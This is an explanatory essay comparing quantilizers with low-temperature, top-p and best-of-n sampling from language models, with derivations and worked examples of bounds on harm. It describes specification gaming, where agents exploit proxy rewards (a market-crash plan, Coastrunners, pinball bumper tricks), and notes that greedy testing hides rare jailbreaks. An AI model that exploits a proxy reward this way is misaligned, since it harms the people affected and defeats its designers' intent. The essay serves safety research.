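# Is low-temperature sampling from an imitator a form of quantilization?

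## What do a quantilizer and a low-temperature sampler each do?

A quantilizer is a proposed decision-maker that aims for good results rather than the best possible ones. It starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same position, ranks them by a stated measure of success, and picks at random from the top few per cent. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the idea in 2015. Low-temperature sampling is a setting on language models that shifts their output towards whatever already had the highest probability.

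A quantilizer and a low-temperature sampler can both start with a distribution derived from human behaviour and concentrate on one part of it, and neither adds actions that the distribution lacks. Someone who hopes that a model copying humans will stay about as moderate as humans might therefore see lowering the temperature as an easy, existing way to quantilize. Whether that is right depends on the details of both procedures.

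### The distribution learned from people

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these step by step gives the probability of a complete text y of length L:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(y_L | y₁, …, y_{L−1}, x)

Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens people wrote get as high a probability as possible, given what came before them. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) states the objective as a sum of log-probabilities over the training text. Because of the logarithm, if people continue a sentence one way 60% of the time and another way 30% of the time, the model scores best by assigning exactly 0.60 and 0.30. It scores worse if it gives the more common continuation a probability of 1. Training therefore rewards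 matching the whole distribution of human behaviour, including rare cases.

The training objective doesn't measure whether a text had good effects. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's recorded choices. A model with only this training is an imitator, and its distribution before any selection is the base distribution, p. Both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) rely mainly on imitation, according to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). To align a model with human preferences, developers then train it on people's comparisons of its outputs, after which it is no longer a pure imitator.

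Even for a pure imitator, p is only an estimate of what people do. Rohatgi and colleagues explain that if the model is flexible enough to represent the human distribution, the estimate converges on it as the data grow, and long texts pose no special difficulty. Otherwise, small errors can compound as the model continues from its own slightly odd tokens into contexts that no human author produced. Calling p "human-like" is therefore an idealisation, and probably a less accurate one for long outputs than for short ones.

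### Taylor's proposal

Taylor was addressing a problem with maximizers, agents that take whichever action scores highest on their utility function. The utility functions people write down leave things out. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of her work ahead of a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference, gives the example of an agent meant to make money on the stock market. If its utility function counts only money, the agent has no reason to avoid crashing the market along the way.

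*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects several small examples of this from ordinary machine learning. A program learning the boat-racing game Coastrunners maximized its score by circling over a single boost, and never completed the race. In simulations that selected walking creatures for speed, some creatures grew large legs and then fell over, which counted as high velocity. Carey writes what the designer wants as U + I, where U is the explicit reward the agent receives and I is everything the designer left implicit, so U alone is a proxy reward. A maximizer of U gives no weight to I, and a wide enough search tends to end up at actions where U is very high and I is very low.

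Taylor keeps the imperfect U but limits how much work it does. To build a q-quantilizer, rank all the actions by U. Start at the top and go down the list until the actions passed so far account for a fraction q of the probability in p. Throw away everything below that line, and draw from what is left in proportion to p. In symbols, an action a inside the top slice gets probability

Q(a) = p(a) / q

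and an action below the line gets zero. An action that straddles the line gets whatever probability remains. The fraction is a fraction of probability, so a 0.1-quantilizer does not take the best tenth of a list of options with equal weights. It takes the best tenth of what the imitated people would do, counting common actions for more.

Suppose someone asks an imitator for a plan to make money on the stock market, and its distribution p gives nonzero probability to only four plans. The proxy utility counts only money. The plans are to buy an index fund (probability 0.60, proxy utility 1), pick some familiar shares (0.30, 3), research a portfolio for weeks (0.099, 6), or make a fortune by causing a crash (0.001, 100). A maximizer always picks the last plan, which is a harmful exploit of the proxy.

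A 0.1-quantilizer keeps the top 0.1 of p's probability mass, using the same ranking. The exploit ranks first, with probability 0.001, and the research plan ranks second, with 0.099, so together they make up exactly 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 gives the exploit a probability of 0.01 and the research plan 0.99, and the two most common plans get zero. Mean proxy utility rises from about 2.19 under p to 6.94. The exploit contributes 1.00 of that 6.94, so the proxy overstates how much better the new distribution is.

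The value of q determines how far the quantilizer departs from imitation. At q = 1 it excludes no actions, so it is the same as the imitator. As q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer that can choose only actions with nonzero probability under p. In the example, a 0.01-quantilizer takes the exploit a tenth of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer always takes it.

The rule raises probabilities only by dividing them by q, so no action can become more than 1/q times as probable as it was under p. Carey states this as a lemma. With q = 0.1 the limit is a factor of ten, and the exploit reaches it, rising in probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred. Taylor's guarantee about expected harm follows from this limit, given suitable assumptions about the harm. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the intuition with a large heap of apples that contains one rotten one. A random pick is very likely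 safe, but a picker who optimizes as hard as possible may end up choosing among only bad apples.

All of this depends on p, because limiting how far an agent departs from ordinary behaviour is worth little if ordinary behaviour is already dangerous. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where trusted distributions come from, and the usual answer is people. In his post *when to use quantilization*, Carey suggests that a teacher may well forget to list some failures in a reward function, but should not leave out mistakes that the teacher often makes. Human demonstrations would then make up for much of what U omits. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes getting the demonstrations from a language model trained on human text. The model is prompted with a description of a good person attempting the task, and its continuations serve as p. The post concedes that the prompt might instead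 produce someone who only believes he is good. When p comes from a language model in this way, the quantilizer and the low-temperature sampler have the same starting point.

### Building one in practice

Nobody can list every text a language model might write and sort the list by utility. The common workaround is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from p, scores each one, and keeps the highest scorer. The score typically comes from a reward model, a second network that estimates how good a response is, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) defines best-of-n as using one. *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that outputs can also be scored without a trained reward model, for example by checking which answer the samples agree on.

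Best-of-n sampling approximates a q-quantilizer when n is about 1/q. With ten draws, the chance that at least one falls in the top tenth is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In the four-plan example, best-of-10 gives the index fund a probability of 0.006, the familiar shares 0.343, the research plan 0.641 and the exploit 0.010. The index fund and the familiar shares together keep over a third of the probability, whereas a true 0.1-quantilizer would discard both. Mean proxy utility is about 5.88, compared with 6.94 for the quantilizer.

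Best-of-n does keep a version of the 1/q limit. It can return an output only if that output appears at least once in n draws, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ for an output with probability p. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) divides this by p to bound how much more probable best-of-n can make the output. The ratio never exceeds n. For the exploit at n = 10, it is about 9.96, just below the quantilizer's ten. Best-of-n therefore approximates the quantilizer very closely on rare, high-scoring outputs, the ones Taylor was worried about.

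In his experiments, Carey instead collected human demonstrations of three simulated control tasks, kept the runs that scored highest on a deliberately faulty proxy, and trained an imitator on those alone. One task was a pinball game with 380 recorded human trajectories. Players can pile up points in it by trapping the ball between two bumpers, so Carey defined the true score to penalize that trick. In all three tasks, agents that maximized the proxy scored high on it but did badly on the true measure, and these quantilizers did better. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat a plain imitator at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the plain imitator at pinball and at driving a car up a hill. The tests were small, with five random seeds for each setting, and the trained networks only approximate the distribution in the definition of a quantilizer.

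The gap between defining a quantilizer and building one may be why the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, likewise called how to train one an open problem. Best-of-n avoids the training problem by leaving the model unchanged and selecting from its outputs, but it needs more samples to be more selective. Imitating a 0.001-quantilizer takes about a thousand samples per answer.

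### Temperature and greedy decoding

Lowering the temperature costs nothing extra, and it needs no score. Before drawing the next token, the sampler raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales so that the results sum to one:

p_T(i) = p(i)^(1/T) / Σⱼ p(j)^(1/T)

We can write the exponent as α = 1/T. At T = 1 the formula leaves the probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5 it squares the odds between any two tokens, so a token twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. As T approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. The limit is greedy decoding, in which the model outputs the most likely token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same text.

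People lower the temperature because the results often read better. *Maximum Likelihood Decoding with RNNs* (Stewart, 2016) shows samples from an early language model trained on newspaper text. At T = 1, the sentences were varied but half-incoherent. One began with a man considered to be a city and ended with a chief financial officer unavailable for comment. At T = 0.5, the grammar improved but the range shrank, and the New York Stock Exchange appeared in two consecutive sentences. The usual explanation is that an imperfect model gives some probability to nonsense, and a lower temperature reduces it.

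Stewart then considers the same setting in a model with no errors to trim, where the result is worse. Imagine a person who knows what day of the week it is 70% of the time and otherwise replies "I don't know". Each of the seven days then accounts for 10% of the answers and "I don't know" for 30%. A perfect imitator at T = 0.5 names each day 6.25% of the time and says "I don't know" 56.25% of the time, so it names a day less than half the time, compared with the person's 70%. If the training data had recorded only whether the person knew, the same temperature would have raised the rate of knowing to 84.5%. The effect of temperature depends on how probability is divided among particular outputs, so an answer that people can phrase in many ways is at a disadvantage against one with a single stock phrase, whatever the merits of either.

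If each of the four plans counts as a single choice, sampling at T = 0.5 squares their probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.09, 0.009801 and 0.000001, and then divides each by the sum, 0.459802. The index fund ends up with a probability of about 0.783, the familiar shares 0.196, the research plan 0.021 and the exploit 0.000002. Greedy decoding picks the index fund every time. A real sampler sharpens one token at a time, which is not the same as sharpening whole texts, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) notes that greedy decoding need not find the most probable whole text.

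| | Proxy utility | Base distribution p | 0.1-quantilizer | Best-of-10 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.006 | 0.783 | 1 |
| Familiar shares | 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.343 | 0.196 | 0 |
| Researched portfolio | 6 | 0.099 | 0.99 | 0.641 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Market-crash exploit | 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.000002 | 0 |
| Mean proxy utility | | 2.19 | 6.94 | 5.88 | 1.50 | 1 |

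The two procedures move in opposite directions from the same starting point. The quantilizer makes the exploit ten times more probable and more than triples the mean proxy utility. Sampling at temperature 0.5 makes the exploit about 460 times less probable and cuts the mean proxy utility by about a third. The gap widens with further selection, because lowering q shifts probability toward the exploit while lowering the temperature shifts it toward the index fund.

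The low-temperature sampler looks more cautious than the quantilizer in this example only because the exploit is rare. Its calculation doesn't use money, crashes or any other result of a plan. It also suppressed the researched portfolio for being rare, although that plan was harmless and, on the proxy's scale, six times as profitable as the index fund. In this example, the less probable plans have higher utility. If the exploit had been the most common plan and the dull plan had been rare, lowering the temperature would have made the sampler choose the exploit more often.

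If we rank the four plans by their probability under p instead of by money, a 0.1-quantilizer buys the index fund every time, as greedy decoding does. Is a low-temperature sampler then a quantilizer that uses probability as its utility, or must a quantilizer's utility measure something about results?

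## Does ranking outputs by their own probability count as having a utility?

Mathematically, a quantilizer can use probability itself as the score. In Carey's definition, the explicit reward U is any function that assigns a number to each action. The logarithm of an action's probability under the base distribution, log p, is such a function, and it ranks actions in the same order as p. A quantilizer with U = log p therefore keeps the most probable actions, up to a total probability of q.

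### Top-p sampling

Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, works in nearly the same way. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2019) proposed it to get better long texts from language models. Before each token, the sampler ranks the vocabulary from most to least probable. It keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, then rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. The threshold is the "p" in the name, but we can call it q to avoid confusion with the base distribution p.

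The two rules differ only at the borderline. A quantilizer keeps exactly q of the probability, so if the last item would take the total past q, only part of that item counts. Top-p keeps the last item whole and ends up with slightly more than q. The four investment plans show both cases, if we treat each plan as a single choice:

| | Base distribution p | Quantilizer on log p, q = 0.7 | Top-p, threshold 0.7 | Either rule at 0.9 |
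|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index fund | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Familiar shares | 0.30 | 0.143 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Researched portfolio | 0.099 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Market-crash exploit | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 0.7, the index fund takes 0.60, leaving room for only 0.10 of the familiar shares' 0.30. The quantilizer divides 0.60 and 0.10 by 0.7, while top-p keeps the full 0.30 and divides 0.60 and 0.30 by 0.9. At q = 0.9, the first two plans fill the threshold exactly and the rules agree. They also agree whenever a single token passes the threshold alone. Hewitt's *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. After the words "My name", the token "is" has over 95% of the probability, so top-p with a threshold of 0.95 allows no other word. A 0.95-quantilizer on log p would do the same.

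For one token at a time, top-p sampling is almost exactly a quantilizer on log p. In practice, people keep a much larger share of the probability mass with top-p sampling than with quantilizers. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) sets the top-p threshold at 0.9 by default, which discards roughly the least probable tenth of the mass. MIRI's examples of quantilizers use q = 0.1 and q = 0.01. With q = 0.1, a quantilizer on log p is the same as greedy decoding whenever the top token has at least a 10% chance.

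### Temperature as a price on distance

Lowering the temperature shrinks the share of unlikely tokens but never takes any of them to zero. There is therefore no cut-off, and outside trivial cases no value of q makes a low-temperature sampler a q-quantilizer. The sampler instead fits a rule that maximizes average utility minus a penalty for moving away from p.

Let Q be the distribution after selection. The KL divergence of Q from p is the average of log(Q/p) over outputs drawn from Q. It is zero when Q equals p and grows as they separate. With log p as the utility and λ as the price of distance, the quantity to maximize is

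J(Q) = Σ Q(y) log p(y) − λ Σ Q(y) log[Q(y) / p(y)]

The logarithm of the ratio splits into log Q minus log p, so log p appears twice. Collecting the terms gives

J(Q) = (1 + λ) Σ Q(y) log p(y) − λ Σ Q(y) log Q(y)

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one output to another must make no difference to J. The derivative with respect to Q(y) is therefore the same for every output, which means that

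(1 + λ) log p(y) − λ log Q(y) = constant

Dividing by λ and undoing the logarithm leaves

Q(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + 1/λ)

This is temperature sampling with exponent α = 1 + 1/λ, or T = λ/(1 + λ). Setting λ = 1 gives T = 0.5. Raising λ to 9 keeps the sampler close to p, at T = 0.9, while lowering it to 1/9 gives T = 0.1. As λ falls to zero, the rule becomes greedy. No positive λ gives a temperature above 1, which would require changing the utility to −log p, so that unusual outputs are rewarded.

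We can check the result on the four plans, using λ = 1 and natural logarithms. Leaving p unchanged scores −0.904. Always buying the index fund has the highest mean log p, −0.511, but its distance from p subtracts another 0.511, for a total of −1.022. Sampling at T = 0.5 scores −0.777, better than either.

A quantilizer also solves a problem of this kind: maximize mean utility without making any action more than 1/q times as probable as it was under p. The best strategy is to raise the top-ranked action to its limit, then the next, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which is the quantilizer's rule. MIRI reports Taylor's version of this result, that quantilization is optimal among strategies with the same bound on cost. So with U = log p, the quantilizer and the low-temperature sampler both maximize mean log p, but the quantilizer has a hard cap on the largest density ratio, while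 the sampler is penalized for the average logarithm of that ratio.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) deliberately adopt this objective in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They use the word "sharpening" for any process that tilts a model towards responses with a higher "self-reward", a score computed from the model alone. In their theory, the self-reward is log p of the complete response. One of their two training methods maximizes the mean self-reward minus a KL penalty, and they state the same exact solution, p raised to the power 1 + 1/λ (they write β for λ). Because their objective concerns complete responses, they describe greedy decoding and low-temperature sampling, which work token by token, as heuristics for it.

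Two features of Huang and colleagues' work make log p look more like a goal than the algebra alone does. First, maximizing it takes search. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but they show that finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. Second, people use the same methods to optimize ordinary utilities. To sharpen at the time of use, Huang and colleagues run best-of-n with log p as the score. In the investment example, best-of-10 on log p would choose the index fund 99.99% of the time. One of their training methods fine-tunes the model on the winners of such draws. Carey built his quantilizers in much the same way, from demonstrations filtered by a proxy, so replacing a single scoring function in the code could turn one system into the other.

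### Almost anything maximizes something

Showing that a sampler maximizes some objective proves little, though, because nearly every sampler does. Let R be any distribution that gives nonzero probability to the same outputs as p, and define U(y) = λ log[R(y)/p(y)]. R is then exactly the distribution that maximizes the mean of U minus λ times the KL divergence from p. If R favours texts with an even number of letters, U gives those texts higher utility. A similar construction works for cut-off rules. If a set of actions holds a fraction q of the probability, and U is 1 inside the set and 0 outside, then sampling from that set is q-quantilization. Even a bug that always deleted the same half of the probability would make the sampler a 0.5-quantilizer for some U.

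*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov et al., 2026) makes the most general case for the optimizing view. It derives greedy decoding, temperature sampling, top-p and several other samplers from one template, which maximizes the model's mean score minus a weighted penalty on the shape of the distribution, within a set of allowed distributions. It concludes that decoders differ mainly in the objective they implicitly optimize. The derivations are correct, and the template is useful for its intended purpose of designing new samplers, but it is weaker as evidence that a particular sampler has a goal. The derivation of top-p, for instance, fixes the permitted tokens as a constraint before any optimizing starts, so the objective explains only how the sampler divides probability among them.

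A sampler's behaviour also doesn't determine which objective it has. In the same template, Ji and colleagues get temperature sampling by rewarding entropy instead of penalizing distance from p, and λ is then equal to the temperature. Sampling at T = 0.5 therefore maximizes log p with either an entropy reward at λ = 0.5 or a KL penalty at λ = 1. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* compares the two solutions. As λ grows, the entropy version tends towards picking all tokens equally often, while the KL version tends towards p.

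The solution to the entropy version at λ = 1 is p, with no sharpening. If maximizing an objective that contains log p were enough for having log p as a utility, an imitator sampled at its normal temperature would have that utility too, and imitation would already be a kind of goal-seeking. Few people who ask whether a sharpened imitator is a quantilizer would accept that conclusion.

In favour of the optimizing view, log p is simple and known before we watch the sampler, so it wasn't invented to fit the behaviour. With one number for the temperature, we can use it to predict what the sampler will do on every prompt. The even-letters utility looks contrived by comparison. But being simple and known in advance can't be the whole test. Alphabetical order is both, yet a machine that picked from the alphabetically first tenth of human plans would satisfy the definition of a quantilizer without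 being what Taylor had in mind.

### What Taylor's utility is for

Carey's post *when to use quantilization* says that a quantilizer sorts actions by the expected utility that would result from carrying them out. Computing this score requires some prediction of what happens next. According to MIRI's summary, the utility function U makes the agent more useful than a digital copy of a person by directing it towards good outcomes, possibly by novel means, while the base distribution keeps it to safer and more predictable strategies.

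If U and p play separate roles, we should be able to change one without changing the other. Suppose the designer of the investment agent learns about the market-crash exploit and lowers the exploit's proxy utility from 100 to −100. People's habits haven't changed, so p stays the same. The 0.1-quantilizer now ranks the researched portfolio first and gives it probability 0.99, gives the remaining 0.01 to familiar shares, and never crashes the market. Sampling at T = 0.5 gives the same probabilities as before, because the designer can make it reflect the new utility only by altering p.

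The probabilities p can also change while the results stay the same. Suppose three firms sell the same index fund under different names, and a third of its buyers go to each. Every purchase has the same consequences as before, so a quantilizer that ranks plans by money behaves as it did. But the imitator now has three options at 0.20 where it had one at 0.60, and the familiar shares, at 0.30, have become the most probable single choice. Greedy decoding switches to them. At T = 0.5, the three funds' combined probability is 0.546, down from 0.783 for the single fund. Stewart's seven weekdays lost out to "I don't know" in the same way. Since an option's score drops when the same product is sold under more names, it is hard to see that score as measuring outcomes.

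When the utility is log p, the KL penalty also stops offsetting the reward. Ordinarily, the reward moves the agent away from human behaviour and the penalty moves it back. In the derivation above, the penalty contains its own log p term, which adds to the reward, so only the entropy term opposes it. Ji and colleagues observe that, for the same λ, the KL version concentrates more on high-scoring tokens than the entropy version does. At λ = 1, the KL version samples at T = 0.5 while the entropy version does no sharpening, so here a penalty for departing from human behaviour makes the sampler less human-like.

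Carey's split between the explicit reward U and the implicit remainder I has a similar problem. The split makes sense when U is money and I is the harm from wrecking a market. If U is log p, I must cancel the log-probability and also supply everything the designer wanted, including money. The sum is still algebraically valid, but U no longer contributes any part of the goal.

The two methods also have different purposes. Taylor meant quantilization to gain utility while increasing risk by at most a factor of 1/q. Hewitt cuts off the tail of a language model's distribution to make the imitation more faithful. The training loss grows without limit as the probability given to a word that turns up approaches zero, so the model learns to spread a little probability over words that nobody would write. Hewitt calls truncation "desmoothing", an attempt to recover the set of words that could have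 come next.

On that account, a perfect imitator would need no truncation, because it would have no spurious probability to remove. Quantilization, however, would still be useful with a perfect base distribution. Even if p matched human investors exactly, the designer would still set q below 1 to make the agent choose better than the average investor does.

Holtzman and colleagues go further and reject log p as something to maximize in open-ended writing. They argue that the best sampler produces text about as probable under the model as human writing, so text can be too probable as well as too improbable, and they tune the threshold to match that level. The procedure closest to a quantilizer on log p was therefore designed by people who didn't think more log p was better. Their intentions don't change the mathematics, but they are relevant to whether sharpening is a trade-off in the sense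 that quantilization is.

### Confidence as evidence about results

Huang and colleagues want better answers, and they use log p because they think a model's confidence may carry information about answer quality. This is the best reply to the objections so far. Taylor never required U to be correct, so if confident answers tend to be good answers, log p might be one more proxy reward, like a game score or a reward model.

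Huang and colleagues say it is unclear in advance whether any self-reward tracks performance on a task, and they describe the usefulness of the most probable response as a tacit assumption of their framing. Their experiments on reasoning tasks mostly support that assumption. In open-ended text, however, Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gave well-formed text high probability in general, but the highest-scoring long passages were often generic and repetitive. They expect less trouble in tasks such as translation, where the input largely determines the output.

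These results aren't in conflict. One would expect a proxy to work on average and fail at its extreme, so Holtzman and colleagues' finding doesn't rule out log p as a proxy. If anything, the finding is a reason to select mildly on log p.

The more serious difficulty is that log p can be perfectly accurate and still favor a bad plan. A forecast of profit is wrong if the plan loses money, and a reward model is wrong if it gives a high score to a response that people dislike. But log p estimates how often people would produce an output, so if most investors pick a bad fund, a model that gives that fund the highest probability has made no error. A high log p is evidence of good results only if people tend to do this sort of thing well, perhaps because they were pursuing good results when they chose. In that case, p already contains some of the selection that U would otherwise have to do.

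So confidence can be evidence for a utility without being one. A designer may still use log p as a proxy for something else, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. If the designer can name that goal and could in principle discover that log p was a poor proxy for it, then there is a utility in Taylor's sense, even if the sampler doesn't compute it. Someone who sets T = 0.5 because the text reads more smoothly may have no goal in mind beyond smooth text.

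Of the self-rewards that Huang and colleagues list, "model-as-judge" is closer to what Taylor wanted. The model that wrote an answer also grades it. Like log p, the grade comes from the model alone, but it also depends on the grading instructions. If a developer changes those instructions to ask for caution instead of accuracy, the ranking will change but the distribution of answers won't. The model may be a poor judge, but its score can be about results, and it passes the test that log p failed in the investment example. The relevant distinction is therefore whether someone can aim the score at an outcome without first changing p, not whether the score comes from inside or outside the model.

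If a quantilizer is any rule that keeps the top fraction q of p on some numerical score, then top-p sampling at a single choice is a quantilizer on log p, apart from the borderline token. Low-temperature sampling doesn't meet even this formal definition, because it has no cut-off. It is a KL-penalized maximizer of log p, and matches a quantilizer only in the greedy limit. If U must instead score expected results and be changeable while p stays fixed, neither sampler qualifies by itself. I think this second definition is closer to what Taylor proposed, since the first would let even alphabetical order count as a utility. The formal definition still matters for safety, because the proof that no action becomes more than 1/q times as probable doesn't depend on what U measures. That limit therefore applies to a quantilizer on log p, whatever we decide about its goals, but the proof doesn't cover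 low-temperature sampling, which has no q.

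## Does sharpened sampling keep the quantilizer's limit on harm?

The quantilizer's limit on harm follows directly from its limit on probabilities. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, on any scale where harm is never negative, and let k be the average harm under the base distribution:

k = Σ p(a) c(a)

A q-quantilizer gives no action more than 1/q times its base probability, so Q(a) ≤ p(a)/q. Multiplying both sides by c(a) keeps the inequality, because c(a) is never negative. Adding up over all actions gives

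Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a) = k/q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most ten times the average harm of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times. MIRI gives these figures in its summary of Taylor's paper. The designer doesn't have to specify c, because the inequality holds for every non-negative cost, including harms that nobody thought of.

Suppose the market crash in the four-plan example does 1,000 units of harm to other people and the other plans do none. Under p, the average harm is 1. The 0.1-quantilizer causes a crash one time in a hundred, so its average harm is 10, which is exactly the limit. A maximizer causes a crash every time, so its average harm is 1,000.

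The proof uses only the quantilizer's largest density ratio. Any sampler whose largest ratio is M does at most M times the base distribution's average harm, whether or not it has a cut-off. So low-temperature sampling has the same kind of limit, which loosens as M grows.

### What the guarantee assumes

Carey states the guarantee for U + I, the explicit reward plus whatever the designer left implicit. He assumes that I averages no worse than −k over the demonstrations, and he lets some actions have hidden gains, up to a ceiling C. The expected performance of a q-quantilizer is then at least

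(mean of U under Q) − k/q − (1 − q)C/q

Setting C = 0 gives Taylor's version. The last term is needed because hidden gains can offset hidden losses in the average. For example, with k = 1, q = 0.1 and C = 5, 90% of what people do could have a hidden gain of 5 and the other 10% a hidden loss of 55. The average is then 4.5 − 5.5 = −1, as assumed. If the quantilizer keeps exactly that 10%, its hidden loss is 55, whereas the limit without the last term would be 10.

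A reply under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* claims that the guarantee fails unless each action's hidden cost has an upper bound. I don't think that is right, because the proof needs hidden cost to have a lower bound and a finite average under p. A single action can be arbitrarily harmful if p makes it rare enough. The reply's concern is still reasonable, since nobody can estimate k well when it depends on very rare and very bad actions.

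Carey's next theorem, also due to Taylor, covers strategies other than quantilizers. Let S be any strategy that uses only actions with nonzero probability under p, and let q be the smallest value of p(a)/S(a). Then S can't guarantee better performance than a q-quantilizer on U. To see why, suppose C = 0 and all the hidden loss falls on the action a with the smallest ratio. Its loss can be as large as k/p(a) without the average under p exceeding k, and S's expected loss is then S(a) × k/p(a), which is k/q.

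That smallest ratio is one divided by the largest density ratio, and we can call it the strategy's effective quantile. A quantilizer with that quantile has the same worst-case limit on harm as the strategy.

If S uses an action that p never takes, the loss from that action can be arbitrarily large, so S has no guarantee. Sharpening never adds such an action. This offers limited reassurance for a language model, because the usual formula for turning the network's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so p rules out no token.

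The guarantee changes again if hidden gains have no ceiling. Carey shows that when hidden losses are bounded, either maximizing U or imitating exactly gives the best guarantee, and no quantilizer in between improves on both. When hidden losses and gains are both unlimited, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Any other strategy must take some action more often than under p and another less often. An adversary can assign a huge loss to the more frequent action and a huge gain to the less frequent one, so that they cancel under p but not under the new strategy.

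Sampling at T = 0.5 raises the probability of choosing the index fund from 0.60 to 0.783 and lowers that of the familiar shares from 0.30 to 0.196. If the index fund has a hidden loss of 1,000/0.60 and the familiar shares have a hidden gain of 1,000/0.30, these average out to zero under p, but the sharpened sampler loses about 652 on average. Multiplying both amounts by a million multiplies that loss by a million. The same problem arises at any temperature below 1, unless all the options are equally likely, and with any quantilizer that changes p. If someone trusts imitation because it works even when good and bad consequences are both unlimited, any sharpening removes that assurance.

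### The effective quantile of a single choice

Temperature sampling with exponent α = 1/T multiplies the probability of an output y by

Q(y)/p(y) = p(y)^(α − 1) / Σ p(z)^α

For α above 1 this ratio grows with p(y), so it is largest for the most probable output. If that output has probability p_max, the effective quantile is

q_eff = Σ p(z)^α / p_max^(α − 1)

The sum in the numerator includes p_max^α, so q_eff is at least p_max. Under greedy decoding, q_eff equals p_max when a single output is the most probable. For the four plans, q_eff is 0.459802/0.60, or about 0.77, at T = 0.5 and 0.60 under greedy decoding.

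Taylor's post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* treats quantilizers and KL-penalized maximizers as two cases of maximizing a score with a penalty on Rényi divergence, a set of distance measures between distributions indexed by an order. Penalizing the order-1 divergence, which is the KL divergence, gives temperature sampling when the score is log p. Penalizing the infinite-order divergence, which is the logarithm of the largest density ratio, gives a quantilizer.

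Taylor warns that a penalty of any finite order can let some actions become much more probable than under the base distribution. In the post's example, an AI can solve Sudoku, but not the way a human would. Its imitation of a human solver usually fails, and so does a quantilizer built on that imitation, unless it samples from a very small top fraction of actions. An agent trained with a finite-order penalty may solve the puzzle by a method that had almost no probability under the imitation.

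When the score is log p, the KL penalty still limits how much an output's probability can grow. Log p can't exceed zero, and the highest-scoring outputs are already the most probable, so they have the least room to grow. A reward for money has no such maximum, and the outputs that earn the most may start out very improbable.

The table compares several rules on the four plans. In each harm column, only one plan is harmful, and the harm is scaled to average 1 under p.

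| | Effective quantile | Limit on average harm | Average harm if only the exploit is harmful | Average harm if only the index fund is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.51 | 1.04 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.77 | 1.30 | 0.002 | 1.30 |
| Greedy | 0.60 | 1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 0.1-quantilizer on money | 0.10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

For a single choice, sharpening has a much tighter limit than the quantilizers Taylor had in mind. In the greedy case, the limit is almost a truism, because nothing can happen more than 100% of the time. A plan that people choose 60% of the time can become at most 1.67 times as common.

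Sampling at T = 0.5 also makes less money on average than sampling from p itself, even though it risks extra harm. Its mean proxy utility is 1.50, compared with 2.19 for p. A quantilizer that ranks by money with q = 0.766 has the same worst-case limit on harm as sampling at T = 0.5, and its mean proxy utility is 2.56.

### Rare harms and common harms

Sharpening makes an output more probable only if p(y)^(α − 1) exceeds Σ p(z)^α. At T = 0.5 this threshold is the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.46 for the four plans, and only the index fund is above it. Outputs below the threshold become less likely, and the rarest lose the largest fraction of their probability. A quantilizer has no such bias against rare actions. A 0.1-quantilizer makes the action ranked first on U ten times as likely, whether its original probability was one in a hundred or one in a billion.

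The best safety argument for sharpening is that it thins the tail of p, which contains the strange, high-scoring actions that people mainly worry about with quantilizers. But if the most common action is harmful, such as buying a fraudulent index fund, sharpening increases the harm, while the 0.1-quantilizer that ranks by money never buys the fund.

The most common action can still be rare. For example, a question might have one stock answer that people give 1% of the time and 9,900 other answers that each have a probability of 0.0001. At T = 0.5, the sampler gives the stock answer about half the time. Greedy decoding always gives it, which makes it a hundred times as likely as it is among people. The effective quantile is then 0.01, as low as a strict quantilizer's, even though greedy decoding doesn't select for unusual answers.

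In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) report evidence that greedy decoding hides rare harms, and they argue against testing language models with one deterministic answer per prompt. Such tests underestimated risk in their experiments, because rare jailbreaks, toxic outputs and policy violations appeared only when they drew many samples and varied the prompts. This is a serious problem for a developer who tests at T = 0 and deploys at T = 1. The finding is partly reassuring for a system that also runs at T = 0, since it will seldom produce the harms that only repeated sampling uncovers.

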